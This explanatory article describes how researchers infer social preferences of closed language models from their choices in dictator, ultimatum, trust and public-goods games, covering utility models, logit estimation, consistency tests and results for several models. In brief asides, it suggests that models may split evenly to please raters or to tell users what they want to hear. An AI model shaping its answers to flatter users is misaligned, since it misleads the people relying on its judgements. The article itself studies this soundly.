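# Measuring social preferences in closed language models from their choices alone

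## Social preferences, economic games and models that can only be queried

A social preference is a willingness to trade one's own payoff against the payoffs of others, or against how equal the payoffs are. Economists and psychologists have studied social preferences in people for decades, mostly by asking volunteers to divide money in simple games. Since about 2023, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have inferred fairness, altruism or reciprocity from the answers. Much of this work concerns closed models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model computes) are kept private by their owners. Outsiders can only send in text and see what the model returns. Studying a model only through its inputs and outputs is called black-box testing.

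A single task shows both the method and its difficulty. In *A Turing Test*, as part of a comparison with 108,314 people, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to divide $100 between itself and another player, who had no say in the split. They ran the task in 30 separate sessions with the version of March 14, 2023 (gpt-4-0314). The model gave away exactly $50 in every usable answer. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about $35 on average, and the human players, mostly students, gave about $26.

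The $50 alone is weak evidence that GPT-4 was generous or fair. An agent that disliked unequal payoffs would split the money evenly, but so would an agent that didn't care about payoffs and had seen this experiment many times in its training text, along with the answer people approve of. An agent that valued both players' payoffs equally and added them up would have no reason to pick $50 over any other amount, since the total is $100 however it divides the money. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes another mechanism that theorists have proposed for human players, in which an even split is a social norm and falling short of it causes psychological discomfort that depends on the size of the shortfall and on how strongly the person tends to follow rules.

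### Four games and how people play them

*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of the economics literature, defines the term through a utility function, which ranks outcomes from one player's point of view. A selfish player *i*'s utility depends only on their own material payoff, U<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>). If the player has social preferences, their utility also depends on the payoff of at least one other player *j*, U<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>j</sub>). The definition covers malice as well as kindness, since someone who pays to make another person poorer also cares about that person's payoff. The standard games all give the player under study an obvious money-maximising move, and economists treat systematic departures from it as a sign of a social preference.

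In the **dictator game**, the one GPT-4 played, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. A self-interested dictator keeps everything. People give away about 28% on average, according to Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study, which *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) uses as its human baseline. Fehr and Charness put the typical figure nearer 20%. The amount depends partly on what the dictator may do. A 2014 re-analysis, listed under *Dictator games* in FORRT's online register of replications, found Engel's results robust with one important exception. It found a significant effect of letting dictators take money as well as give it, where Engel had reported none.

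In the **ultimatum game**, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both care only about money, the responder accepts any positive amount and the proposer, foreseeing this, offers the least possible. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40% on average and responders reject 16% of offers. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, note that offers below 20% are often rejected. They also explain that experimenters like to run the two games together because human proposers typically offer more than dictators give, which suggests that part of an ultimatum offer is meant to avoid rejection. A rejection is easier to interpret than an offer,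 because the responder gives up money and, in a game played once, gets nothing back for it.

In the **trust game**, an investor chooses how much of a sum to send to a second player, the banker. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the banker decides how much to return. A self-interested banker returns nothing, so a self-interested investor who expects this sends nothing. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. In the human baseline used by *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), investors send about half of what they have and bankers return about 37% of the tripled amount. At those averages, an investor with $100 sends $50, the banker receives $150 and returns about $55, and the investor gains only about $5. The banker's choice is evidence of reciprocity or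 altruism. The investor's choice is harder to interpret, because a selfish investor who expected a generous banker would also send money.

In a **public goods game**, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. In the version that Mei and colleagues used, each of four players receives half of everything in the pot, so a contributed dollar returns 50 cents to the contributor and $2 to the group. Each player earns the most by contributing nothing, but the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything. People contribute 37.7% on average, a figure Affonso takes from the human literature. The standard meta-analysis of that literature, Zelmer's *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (2003), covers 27 studies and 711 groups. When players know which round is the last, contributions start well above zero and fall to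 almost nothing as the end approaches, according to the literature surveyed in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*.

### Why researchers put these games to language models

Researchers study closed models through their choices partly because they have few other ways to examine them. In the summary printed with the 2024 journal version of their paper (reposted by the legal-technology group EDRM), Mei and colleagues write that much AI programming is proprietary, so methods of assessing AI by observing its behaviour are essential. Knowing how models are generally trained does not help much either. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text and then adjust it using human ratings of its answers, and Mei and colleagues point out that neither step yields a well-defined objective for dividing $100. They knew of no evidence that OpenAI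 had tuned either of the models they tested for these games.

The other reason is that models now make decisions of this kind for people. Affonso mentions a shopping assistant from the company Perplexity that carries out purchases, and marketplaces in which AI agents bargain on both sides. How readily a model concedes or cooperates affects what its user ends up with, and a new version may act quite differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In Affonso's data, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated in this game 50.3% of the time and the later GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. A company that replaced one model with the other would not learn of this difference from the usual tests of ability.

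Delegation also changes whose money is at stake. In the games the model divides a sum described as its own, but when it negotiates for a user, any generosity comes at the user's expense, which the user may or may not want. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* uses the dictator and ultimatum games to study what people expect of a model that acts on their behalf.

### What an outside tester controls, sees and cannot see

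A tester usually reaches a closed model through an API, which lets a program send text and receive the reply. The tester writes the prompt, which contains the rules of the game and the question, and often can also write the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. Mei and colleagues left the system prompt at the default, "You are a helpful assistant." *BehaviorBench* (2026), a recent collection of behavioural-science tasks for AI models, uses nearly the same $100 dictator prompt, but its system prompt casts the model as a player in an economics game. Even this small difference gives the model information about the situation it is in. Larger changes can produce almost any split. In the slides *AI Behavioral Science*, Mei, Xie and colleagues present short system prompts that lead a chatbot to give 70%, 50% or 30%; the prompt for 70% begins by telling the model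 that it is naturally generous.

Many APIs also let the tester set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. A higher temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often. Because answers can vary, testers ask the same question many times. Polachek and colleagues queried each of ten models, among them GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, 150 times in every condition at the default temperature. Mei and colleagues compare the resulting distribution of answers to what one person might do if asked repeatedly. Thirty answers from GPT-4 are therefore no substitute for thirty participants, since a human data set mostly holds one answer from each of many people.

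Besides answers and refusals, a few services report the probabilities of individual tokens, which show how close the model came to a different choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites work that estimates attitudes to risk from such probabilities. Other services show the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or a summary of it. In the experiments of Polachek and colleagues, only DeepSeek-R1 did so. Written reasoning can suggest explanations for a choice, but it is itself an output and may not match the process that produced the choice.

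An outside tester of a closed model cannot inspect the weights or the computation between prompt and answer, and normally cannot search the training data to see how often the dictator game appears. The tester also cannot be sure that a product name refers to the same system from one month to the next. Mei and colleagues warn that different versions of the same chatbot can answer the same question differently, especially on the public website, and advise testers to use the API and specify the exact version. Researchers can inspect the internal activity of an open-weight model because anyone can download its weights. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) is about the mechanism behind altruistic behaviour, and cites earlier work on breaking a model's internal activity down into parts that people can interpret.

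### Payoffs that nobody receives

Experimenters who study people try to make selfishness attractive. They pay real money, let participants meet only once and keep them anonymous. Fehr and Charness explain that this rules out hope of later benefit and worry about reputation as reasons to be kind. People still give under these conditions, even though it costs them money, and in some experiments the stakes are as high as $10,000.

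A language model loses nothing when it gives away $50 in an experiment. Mei and colleagues say they could not pay the chatbots and instead asked them how they would act. With no budget to limit them, Polachek and colleagues could offer models a larger stake than people had received in the ultimatum experiment they copied. That experiment, run in villages in Northeast India, used stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the latter worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. For the models, they added a stake of 200,000 rupees.

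Johnson and Mislin found that when people play the trust game, the amount investors send depends significantly on whether payment is random and whether the partner is simulated. A typical test of a language model involves no payment, and often the partner is only mentioned in the prompt. Such tests show how a model allocates payoffs described in a text. They do not directly measure social preferences, if a social preference means willingness to give up something of one's own. This may matter less for forecasting how a model will bargain for a user, because there too the model gives up nothing of its own.

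### Three readings of the same result

Read most cautiously, GPT-4's even split describes how this version behaved under the prompts used. It gave $50 every time with this wording, this system prompt and a temperature of 1. Repeating the test can establish that result firmly, but claims about other wordings or other games require further tests. Einwiller and colleagues broadened the test with eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B. They varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, and phrased the instructions in ten neutral ways. Most of the models still centred on an even split, though some often strayed from it.

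A more ambitious reading treats the choices as evidence of an **"as if" preference**, meaning a utility function that the model's choices would fit if it were maximising one. Mei and colleagues conclude that their chatbots acted as if they were maximising an average of their own and their partner's payoffs. Economists do the same for people, calling it revealed preference, without claiming that anyone performs the calculation. The function is useful if it summarises many choices in a few numbers and predicts new ones, which it can fail to do. Abels and colleagues describe a preference as "an inferred latent quantity whose stability and external validity must be tested", which no single action reveals. They stress that in games with other players, an action also reflects mistakes and beliefs about those players. A model may look selfish only because it planned badly, or cooperative because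 it predicts that its partner will reciprocate.

The strongest reading is that a **value inside the model causes the choices**. This value would be an internal state that represents the other player's payoff, or fairness, and altering it would change the choice. Philosophers disagree about when such a state counts as a value, but choices in the games are also consistent with many possible causes. Einwiller and colleagues list bias from training, the absence of any self-interest or goals, and over-reliance on fairness as a safe answer, and they consider the possible explanations hard to isolate. Black-box tests can make some explanations less likely. For instance, if a model splits evenly in a task that resembles no published experiment, memorised examples become a poorer explanation.

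How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A firm that uses a model to negotiate deliveries can rely on a good "as if" prediction, provided its negotiations resemble the tests. Someone who wants to know how the model will act in untested circumstances has more reason to ask what causes its choices.

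## How repeated choices are turned into a preference estimate

To estimate an "as if" preference, a researcher writes down a utility function with one or more unknown weights, then looks for the weights that would make the observed choices the best ones available. Depending on the choices, the range of weights that fits can be narrow or almost unrestricted. GPT-4's thirty even splits of $100 fit a wide range, as a calculation with a simple utility function shows.

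### Inequality aversion as two weights

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed this function in 1999. A player who receives x, and whose partner receives y, has utility

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The player's utility is their own money, minus α for every dollar they are behind the other player and β for every dollar they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β) and that β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1, a player would throw away a dollar to be a dollar less far ahead, which they thought very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to take $1.25 from the other player.

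Suppose a dictator has $1 and gives away a share s of no more than half. The dictator keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so

U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Utility changes with s at the rate 2β − 1, because each dollar given costs the dictator one dollar but narrows the gap with the recipient by two. The dictator therefore gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if β is below 0.5. GPT-4's even splits put its β between 0.5 and 1, and repeating the game would not narrow that range if GPT-4 kept splitting evenly. The splits also can't be used to estimate α, because a dictator who gives half or less never has less than the recipient.

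A dictator who gives away a share s of more than half ends up with less than the recipient. Utility is then (1 − s) − α(2s − 1), which falls as s rises for any α of zero or more. Some system prompts led a chatbot to give away 70%, which the function can describe only if α is below −0.5. That means treating the chatbot as enjoying having less than the recipient.

Gifts between nothing and half are also a problem for the function, which allows them only when β is exactly 0.5 and the dictator is indifferent. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment in which about 60% of people gave an amount in this range, and they concede that the data refute the prediction. They propose making each extra dollar of advantage more uncomfortable than the last, so that a dictator closes only part of the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average gift of about $35 could come from a function like that or from a mixture of even splits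 and much smaller gifts, so a tester needs the whole distribution of answers, not only the average.

To measure α, a tester needs a player who can end up behind, such as the responder in the ultimatum game. A responder offered a share s below half would be behind by 1 − 2s. Rejecting gives both players nothing and a utility of zero, so the responder accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero. If s is the lowest share the responder accepts, then

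α = s / (1 − 2s)

A responder who accepts 20% but nothing lower has an α of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A lowest accepted share of 30% gives 0.75, 40% gives 2 and 45% gives 4.5. Because α rises steeply as s approaches one half, a small error in the threshold can become a large error in α. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) fitted the function to models of that time. Llama 2 13B rejected every offer, and its α was too large to plot.

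A proposer with β below 0.5 offers whatever they expect the responder to accept, so ultimatum offers reveal little about β. A tester can learn more by changing the dictator's options to either $10 for itself and nothing for the other player, or x dollars each. The uneven option is worth 10 − 10β to the dictator, and the even one x. A dictator who takes the even option at x = $5 but refuses it at x = $4 has a β between 0.5 and 0.6.

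### Helping someone who is already ahead

In 2002, Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, wrote utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs, with one weight for each position:

U = (1 − ρ)x + ρy when the player is ahead

U = (1 − σ)x + σy when the player is behind

Setting ρ = β and σ = −α gives the Fehr-Schmidt function. Unlike −α, σ can be positive, in which case a player who is behind still wants the other player to have more. Charness and Rabin use the term "difference aversion" when σ is negative and ρ is positive, "competitive preferences" when both are negative, and "social-welfare preferences" when both are positive and ρ is at least as large as σ.

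A single choice can separate these cases. Suppose a model can choose $10 for each player, or $9 for itself and $15 for the other. Under Fehr-Schmidt, the second option is worth 9 − 6α, which is below 10 for every permitted α. Under Charness-Rabin, it is worth 9 + 6σ, so a model with σ above one sixth takes it. The dictator game offers no such choice because the total is fixed, and a dictator gives more than half only if σ exceeds 0.5. Charness and Rabin ran 29 games in which 467 people made 1,697 decisions. About half of the participants made small sacrifices that raised the total even though they widened the gap, and few paid to lower another person's payoff to their own level. An experimenter using only the standard games would not see the first pattern.

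A further parameter, θ, stands for reciprocity. If the other player has misbehaved, the model subtracts θ from both ρ and σ. When a responder in the ultimatum game sees a low offer as misbehaviour, the weight on the proposer's payoff is therefore σ − θ, and s/(1 − 2s) measures θ − σ by the same algebra as before. A tester can't distinguish a dislike of being behind from a wish to punish using the rejection threshold alone. Fehr and Schmidt accept that their α could reflect either motive. The tester could separate the two by telling the responder that a lottery produced the offer, since nobody has then misbehaved.

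### Social value orientation as an angle

Psychologists often compress a set of allocations into one angle, the **social value orientation (SVO)**. In the SVO Slider Measure, the chooser answers six items. Each item is a range running from one pair of payoffs to another, and the chooser picks a point on it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, turned each range into nine lettered options so that a language model could answer in text. The score is

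SVO = arctan[(mean payoff to the other − 50) / (mean payoff to oneself − 50)]

A selfish chooser scores within about 8 degrees of zero. By convention, a score above 57.15 degrees counts as altruistic, one from 22.45 to 57.15 as prosocial, one from −12.04 to 22.45 as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive. These cut-offs lie halfway between the scores of idealised types. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) gave the test to US residents on Amazon's online labour market in six waves between 2015 and 2019 (*Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*). The average score was 23.86 degrees, just inside the prosocial range, with a standard deviation of 13.96.

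The table below works through the six items for two choosers. One always picks the option with the smallest gap between the payoffs, and the other always picks the option with the largest total. Each pair lists the chooser's own payoff first.

| Item | Range of options | Smallest gap | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (85, 85) to (85, 15) | (85, 85) | (85, 85) |
| 2 | (85, 15) to (100, 50) | (100, 50) | (100, 50) |
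| 3 | (50, 100) to (85, 85) | (85, 85) | (85, 85) |
| 4 | (50, 100) to (85, 15) | (63, 68) | (50, 100) |
| 5 | (100, 50) to (50, 100) | (75, 75) | any option |
| 6 | (100, 50) to (85, 85) | (85, 85) | (85, 85) |

The chooser who minimises gaps allocates a mean of 82.17 to itself and 74.67 to the other player. Subtracting 50 from each gives 32.17 and 24.67. Dividing the second by the first gives a ratio of 0.767, which corresponds to an angle of 37.5 degrees.

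The chooser that maximises the total makes the same choice in four items. In item 5 every option adds up to 150, so this chooser has no reason to prefer any of them. If it takes (100, 50), its means are 84.17 and 75.83 and its score is 37.1 degrees. If it takes the option at the other end, its score is 52.9 degrees. A score of 37 degrees could therefore come from an agent that would give up money to keep payoffs level or from one that would accept any gap that enlarged the total.

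The slider has nine secondary items that distinguish a preference for equality from a preference for the largest total. In each item, the range of options includes a point where both players receive the same amount, and a chooser who wants equality picks that point. In six of the items the total is highest at one end of the range, so a chooser who wants the largest total picks that end (in the other three the total is constant). The tester computes the average distance of the choices from the most equal options and from the options with the largest total, then divides the first distance by the sum of both. The result runs from 0 for pure inequality aversion to 1 for pure maximisation of the total. A study that reports only the angle from the six primary items does not distinguish between these two preferences.

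A model's mistakes also affect the angle. In a transcript from Zhang and colleagues, a model told to act as an altruist took 85 for itself and gave the other player 50, although it could have given the other player 85 without taking less for itself. Its explanation swapped the two numbers. The scoring formula would count this mistake as a lack of concern for the other player. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) found that SVO scores changed with the type of prompt and the order of the options.

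### Answers that vary when the question does not

Everything so far assumes that the chooser always takes the best option. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and the proportions contain information. In a **random utility model**, a chooser takes the option with the higher utility more often, but not always. The most common version, the logit, gives the probability of choosing A over B as

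P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−λ(U<sub>A</sub> − U<sub>B</sub>)])

Here λ is the choice precision. At λ = 0 the chooser picks either option with equal probability, and as λ grows the chooser picks the option with higher utility almost every time. The log odds of choosing A over B are easier to work with, and they equal λ(U<sub>A</sub> − U<sub>B</sub>).

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times to choose between $10 for itself with $2 for another player, and $7 each. The model takes the even split 80 times. With the Fehr-Schmidt function the even split is worth 7 and the other option is worth 10 − 8β, so the difference is 8β − 3. The odds are 80 to 20, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. This gives

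λ(8β − 3) = 1.39

This single equation has two unknowns. It holds for β = 0.5 with λ = 1.39, but also for β = 0.75 with λ = 0.46, and for β = 0.4 with λ = 6.93. The model may put a large weight on the gap (high β) and choose with a lot of noise (low λ), or put just enough weight on it to favor one option and choose with little noise. The 80 answers establish only that β is above 3/8, the value at which both options would be equally good.

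The tester now raises the other player's payoff in the uneven option from $2 to $4 and asks another 100 times. This time the model takes the even split 50 times. The difference in utility is 6β − 3 and the logarithm of even odds is zero, so

λ(6β − 3) = 0

β must be 0.5 unless the model answers entirely at random, and its answers to the first menu rule that out. Substituting this value into the first equation gives λ = 1.39. The other two pairs do not fit the answers to the new menu, because β = 0.75 with λ = 0.46 predicts about 67 even splits and β = 0.4 with λ = 6.93 predicts one or two. If the 200 answers are independent, the standard error is about 0.02 for β and 0.37 for λ, so the estimate of the preference (β) is much more certain than that of the precision (λ).

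The most informative menus are those on which the model's answers vary. A menu on which the model always gives the same answer would have helped far less, because unanimous answers are compatible with any sufficiently large λ. GPT-4's thirty even splits have this problem.

Those are also the menus where other influences can distort the estimate most. Fifty even splits out of 100 could come from a model that answered "A" every time while the tester alternated which option came first. Counting the answers separately for each order would expose this, because the model would take the even split every time in one order and never in the other. Models may also lapse and answer at random. If a model does so in a tenth of cases, 80 even splits out of 100 imply that it takes the even split 83% of the time when it responds to the payoffs. A tester can estimate the rate of lapses by including a menu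 such as $10 each against $1 each, where no plausible preference favours the second option. Abels and colleagues estimate the preference weights together with lapses, choice precision and a tendency to repeat earlier actions. They also allow for limited planning in games with several rounds.

### An exact result for one-token answers

With people, the logit formula is an assumption about how choices vary. In July 2026, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, showed that it holds exactly for a language model that must answer with a single token. Before each token, a model computes a score u for every entry in its vocabulary. A rule called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, using the temperature T:

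P(i) = exp(u<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(u<sub>j</sub>/T)

Drawing a token this way is equivalent to adding a random shock to each score and picking the token with the highest total, where the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with scale T. This is the random utility model, with the scores as utilities. The log odds of "A" against "B" equal the score of "A" minus the score of "B", all divided by T.

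The equivalence is a fact about sampling and holds for any prompt, even one that asks for the capital of France, so it does not show that the scores reflect a stable preference. Buchanan and Foster make the same distinction and therefore tested whether the scores have the properties a preference should have.

Their task concerned risk and involved no second player. In June 2026 they asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation. Seven were open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families, whose scores they could read directly. The five closed models were GPT-4o (August 2024 version), GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For these they put up to 400 pairs of portfolios to each model, 20 times in each order at a temperature of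 1. They then used maximum likelihood, which searches for the weights that make the observed counts as probable as possible. If the model chose A in Y<sub>j</sub> of n<sub>j</sub> answers to pair j, and the weights imply a probability p<sub>j</sub>, the quantity to maximise is

Σ<sub>j</sub> [Y<sub>j</sub> ln p<sub>j</sub> + (n<sub>j</sub> − Y<sub>j</sub>) ln(1 − p<sub>j</sub>)]

The two-menu example above is the smallest case of this method, with two menus and two unknown weights. With hundreds of menus, no pair of weights fits every count exactly, so the estimate is the pair that fits the counts best overall.

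The six tests, and the range of scores that Buchanan and Foster report, were as follows. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Test | What passing requires | Seven open-weight models | Five closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the labels on offer | 0.758–1.000 | 0.964–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.000–0.836 | 0.000–0.072 |
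| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C goes with preferring A to C | 0.957–1.000 | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | Gradual changes in a portfolio pass through a point of indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse option leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 | 0.301–0.802 |

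The models' choices were coherent about return and risk, but they also depended on how the options were presented. The best reflexivity score among the closed models was 0.072, which means that when the same portfolio appeared under both labels, the model chose one label about 96% of the time. Buchanan and Foster point out that this has no economic consequence when the options are identical, since the model ends up with the same portfolio either way. But it matters for estimation, because the menus near indifference carry most of the information about the weights. To correct for this, they presented every pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two log odds, which cancels a constant preference for one position.

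Such corrections do not remove the failures of independence. GPT-4o scored 0.301 on the independence test. For a single comparison, this score corresponds to the odds between two portfolios changing by a factor of more than five when a third, plainly inferior portfolio is added to the menu. Such a change may alter the apparent strength of a model's preference without changing which of the two options it prefers. Weights fitted to one set of menus may therefore be unreliable for predicting how often the model will choose an option from a longer list.

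All twelve models were risk averse by this estimate, with the strongest aversion nearly four times the weakest. To check the method, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045 on their scale, then estimated its risk aversion from pairs of portfolios left out of the training. They recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456. This is good evidence that the procedure can find a preference of the assumed form when a model has one, but the test was easy because the training targeted the same quantity they then measured.

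This method measures preferences over return and risk, not social preferences. To adapt it, a tester would replace return and risk with the model's own payoff and the gap between that payoff and the other player's. The tester would also have to rerun the six tests, because a model that chooses coherently between return and risk may not do so when the choice is about payoffs to itself and another player.

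The derivation also depends on the model's answering at once. Many current models first write a chain of reasoning, and the probability of the answer "A" is then an average over every chain the model might have written:

P(A) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r) · P(A | r)

The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model gives it, so the last token is nearly certain. Answers vary because the reasoning varies between runs. If the reasoning leads to an even split in half of the runs and to keeping the money in the other half, the answers are 50:50, even though the scores of the two labels are never close. The temperature now acts on hundreds of earlier tokens, so λ no longer has a simple relationship to it. A tester can still fit a logit to the proportions, as economists do with people, but the logit form is again an assumption that the data might reject. Buchanan and Foster studied only models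 answering without such reasoning, and they leave open whether the same preferences persist when a model deliberates.

### Testing for consistency without choosing a formula

An estimate of β or σ is meaningful only if the formula is roughly right. Economists also have a test that does not require a formula, the **generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP)**, which applies to choices from budgets in which the cost of giving varies.

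Suppose a model has $120 and giving the other player $1 costs it $2. It keeps $20 and gives $50. In another task, it has $60 and giving $1 costs 50 cents. It keeps $50 and gives $20. In each task, the model could have afforded the split it chose in the other, with $30 left over in the first task and $15 in the second. It therefore preferred the first split in one task and the second split in the other. No utility function that rises with both payoffs can produce both choices, because each split would have to be better than the other.

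GARP rules out such loops of any length. If each outcome in a series of choices was affordable when the chooser picked the one before it, then the first outcome must not have been affordable with money left over when the chooser picked the last. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices passes this test exactly when some utility function that rises with both payoffs would produce them. Researchers grade failures by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradiction. In the example, each rejected outcome would have used only 75% of the budget, so the grade is 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

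Passing the test shows that a suitable utility function exists, but not which one. A model passes if it keeps everything, gives everything away, or always equalizes payoffs regardless of what giving costs. Passing is therefore not evidence of kindness, and it does not show that the same function would fit if the tester reworded the task.

Some sets of budgets cannot produce a GARP failure. If a tester varies the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100 to $1,000 and giving a dollar always costs a dollar, the budget lines never cross and any pattern of splits passes, however erratic. Even when budgets cross, random choices will sometimes pass if there are only a few budgets, so testers need to report how often random choices would do as well. GARP also takes one choice per budget, while a language model may give several. If the tester averages a model's answers first, the averages can pass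 even though many of the individual runs would fail.

Ordinary budgets, in which giving costs the chooser something, also hide one kind of inequality aversion, the willingness to destroy money to narrow a gap. Fehr and Charness's *Online Appendix for Social Preferences* describes an experiment with upward-sloping budget lines, where people who were behind could reduce the gap only by lowering both payoffs. Eight of the 34 participants did so. The sample is small, but a tester would need this sort of task to look for the same behaviour in a model. According to Abels and colleagues, revealed-preference studies of language models have so far found substantial consistency, along with effects of context.

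### Why a thousand answers are not a thousand subjects

The answers of a thousand people vary mostly because the people differ. A thousand answers from one model to one prompt are draws from a single probability distribution, and a tester can almost eliminate their spread by lowering the temperature. A standard significance test comparing the two groups treats both kinds of spread as the same. Reporting where the model's estimate falls among people is more informative. For instance, a model that scored 37.5 degrees on the SVO slider would be about one standard deviation above the mean that Frei and colleagues found.

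The right width for the error bars depends on the claim. Suppose a tester collects 100 answers to each of ten wordings of the same menu, and the model chooses an even split in 800 of the 1,000 answers. If the claim concerns only these ten wordings and this version of the model, the answers can be treated as independent draws, and the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. But suppose five of the wordings produced an even split every time and the other five only 60% of the time. If the claim is about how the model handles this kind of choice, the wordings are a sample of just ten from the many that the tester could have written. The standard error computed from the ten percentages is 6.7 points, about five times as large, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 65% to 95%. Adding twenty more wordings would help narrow this interval, while collecting 10,000 answers to each of the original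 ten would barely change it.

A tester should group answers by wording or by menu before computing the error. One way is to use clustered standard errors. Another is to redraw whole wordings at random, each with all of its answers, and repeat the estimate many times. To compare two models, the tester should give both the same wordings and measure the difference between the models on each wording.

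Buchanan and Foster define their unit of observation as one model facing one menu. For the closed models, however, they compute errors from the likelihood, which assumes that repeated answers to a menu are independent given the probability the formula assigns. If the formula is slightly wrong for a menu, all the answers to that menu are off in the same direction, and the error bars come out too narrow. Their fine-tuned open-weight models hint at a similar problem. They say both target values lie within the 95% intervals, but by their reported standard errors, each target is more than three standard errors from its estimate. The estimates are still close enough to be useful, even though the error bars are too small.

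For a claim about language models in general, the unit of analysis is the model, so twelve models give at most twelve observations, however many times a tester queries each one. The effective number is probably lower, because models from one developer are likely to share training data and methods, and two sizes of the same Llama or Qwen release are closely related.

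## Experiments in which the model alone decides the split

In the dictator game, the model divides a sum and the other player cannot respond. The model need not consider whether its offer will be rejected, as it would in the ultimatum game, or whether the other player will send money back, as it would in the trust game. A tester can therefore interpret a gift without knowing what the model expects the other player to do. For this reason, according to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, researchers regard the dictator game as a pure measure of prosociality.

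Even when strategy plays no role, a dictator who gives half may be following a norm without caring about the recipient. A language model could have further non-strategic reasons to give half. If the people who rate its answers during training prefer polite and agreeable ones, the model may learn that an even split sounds best. It may be guessing what the user wants to hear. It may also answer "half" by default to any question about dividing something between two parties, whatever the payoffs.

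### Ten open-weight models and a pot of money

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, reports the most detailed set of dictator experiments on open-weight models. The researchers excluded closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, so their results apply to those models only by analogy. They did so because outsiders can't download closed models and repeat the experiments. One of their methods also requires access to a model's internal activity.

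In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, the model chose what proportion of a pot to offer. The recipient could reject the offer, but the model would then keep everything, so a rejection could never reduce its payoff. As a check, they also ran a "pie game", in which the other player chooses which of the two shares to take. A selfish player should split the pot evenly in this game, and all eight models they tested came close to doing so. However, a model that always splits evenly would also pass this check.

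Cook and colleagues wrote the dictator prompt in three ways. In one, the pot is to be divided "between us", which makes the user the recipient. In another, the model plays Player A against Player B. In the third, it advises Player A, and the prompt adds that Player A wants the highest possible number of points. Each model gave 120 answers. The average offers below are calculated from their regressions and apply to prompts that did not ask for a rationale. The calculation leaves out the size of the pot, which made almost no difference.

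| Model | User is the recipient | Model plays Player A | Model advises Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 45% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16% | 44% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 51% | 6% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 44% | 30% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 47% | 35% |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 49% | 49% | 44% |
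| Phi 4 | 54% | 45% | 52% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 51% | 54% | 53% |

Eight of the ten models offered roughly half when they played Player A. Gemma 3 offered nothing in any version. Llama 4 Maverick offered almost nothing unless the user was the recipient, which is consistent with a tendency to please the user. But the two Mistral Small models offered the user much less than they offered Player B, so that tendency can't explain all the results in the table.

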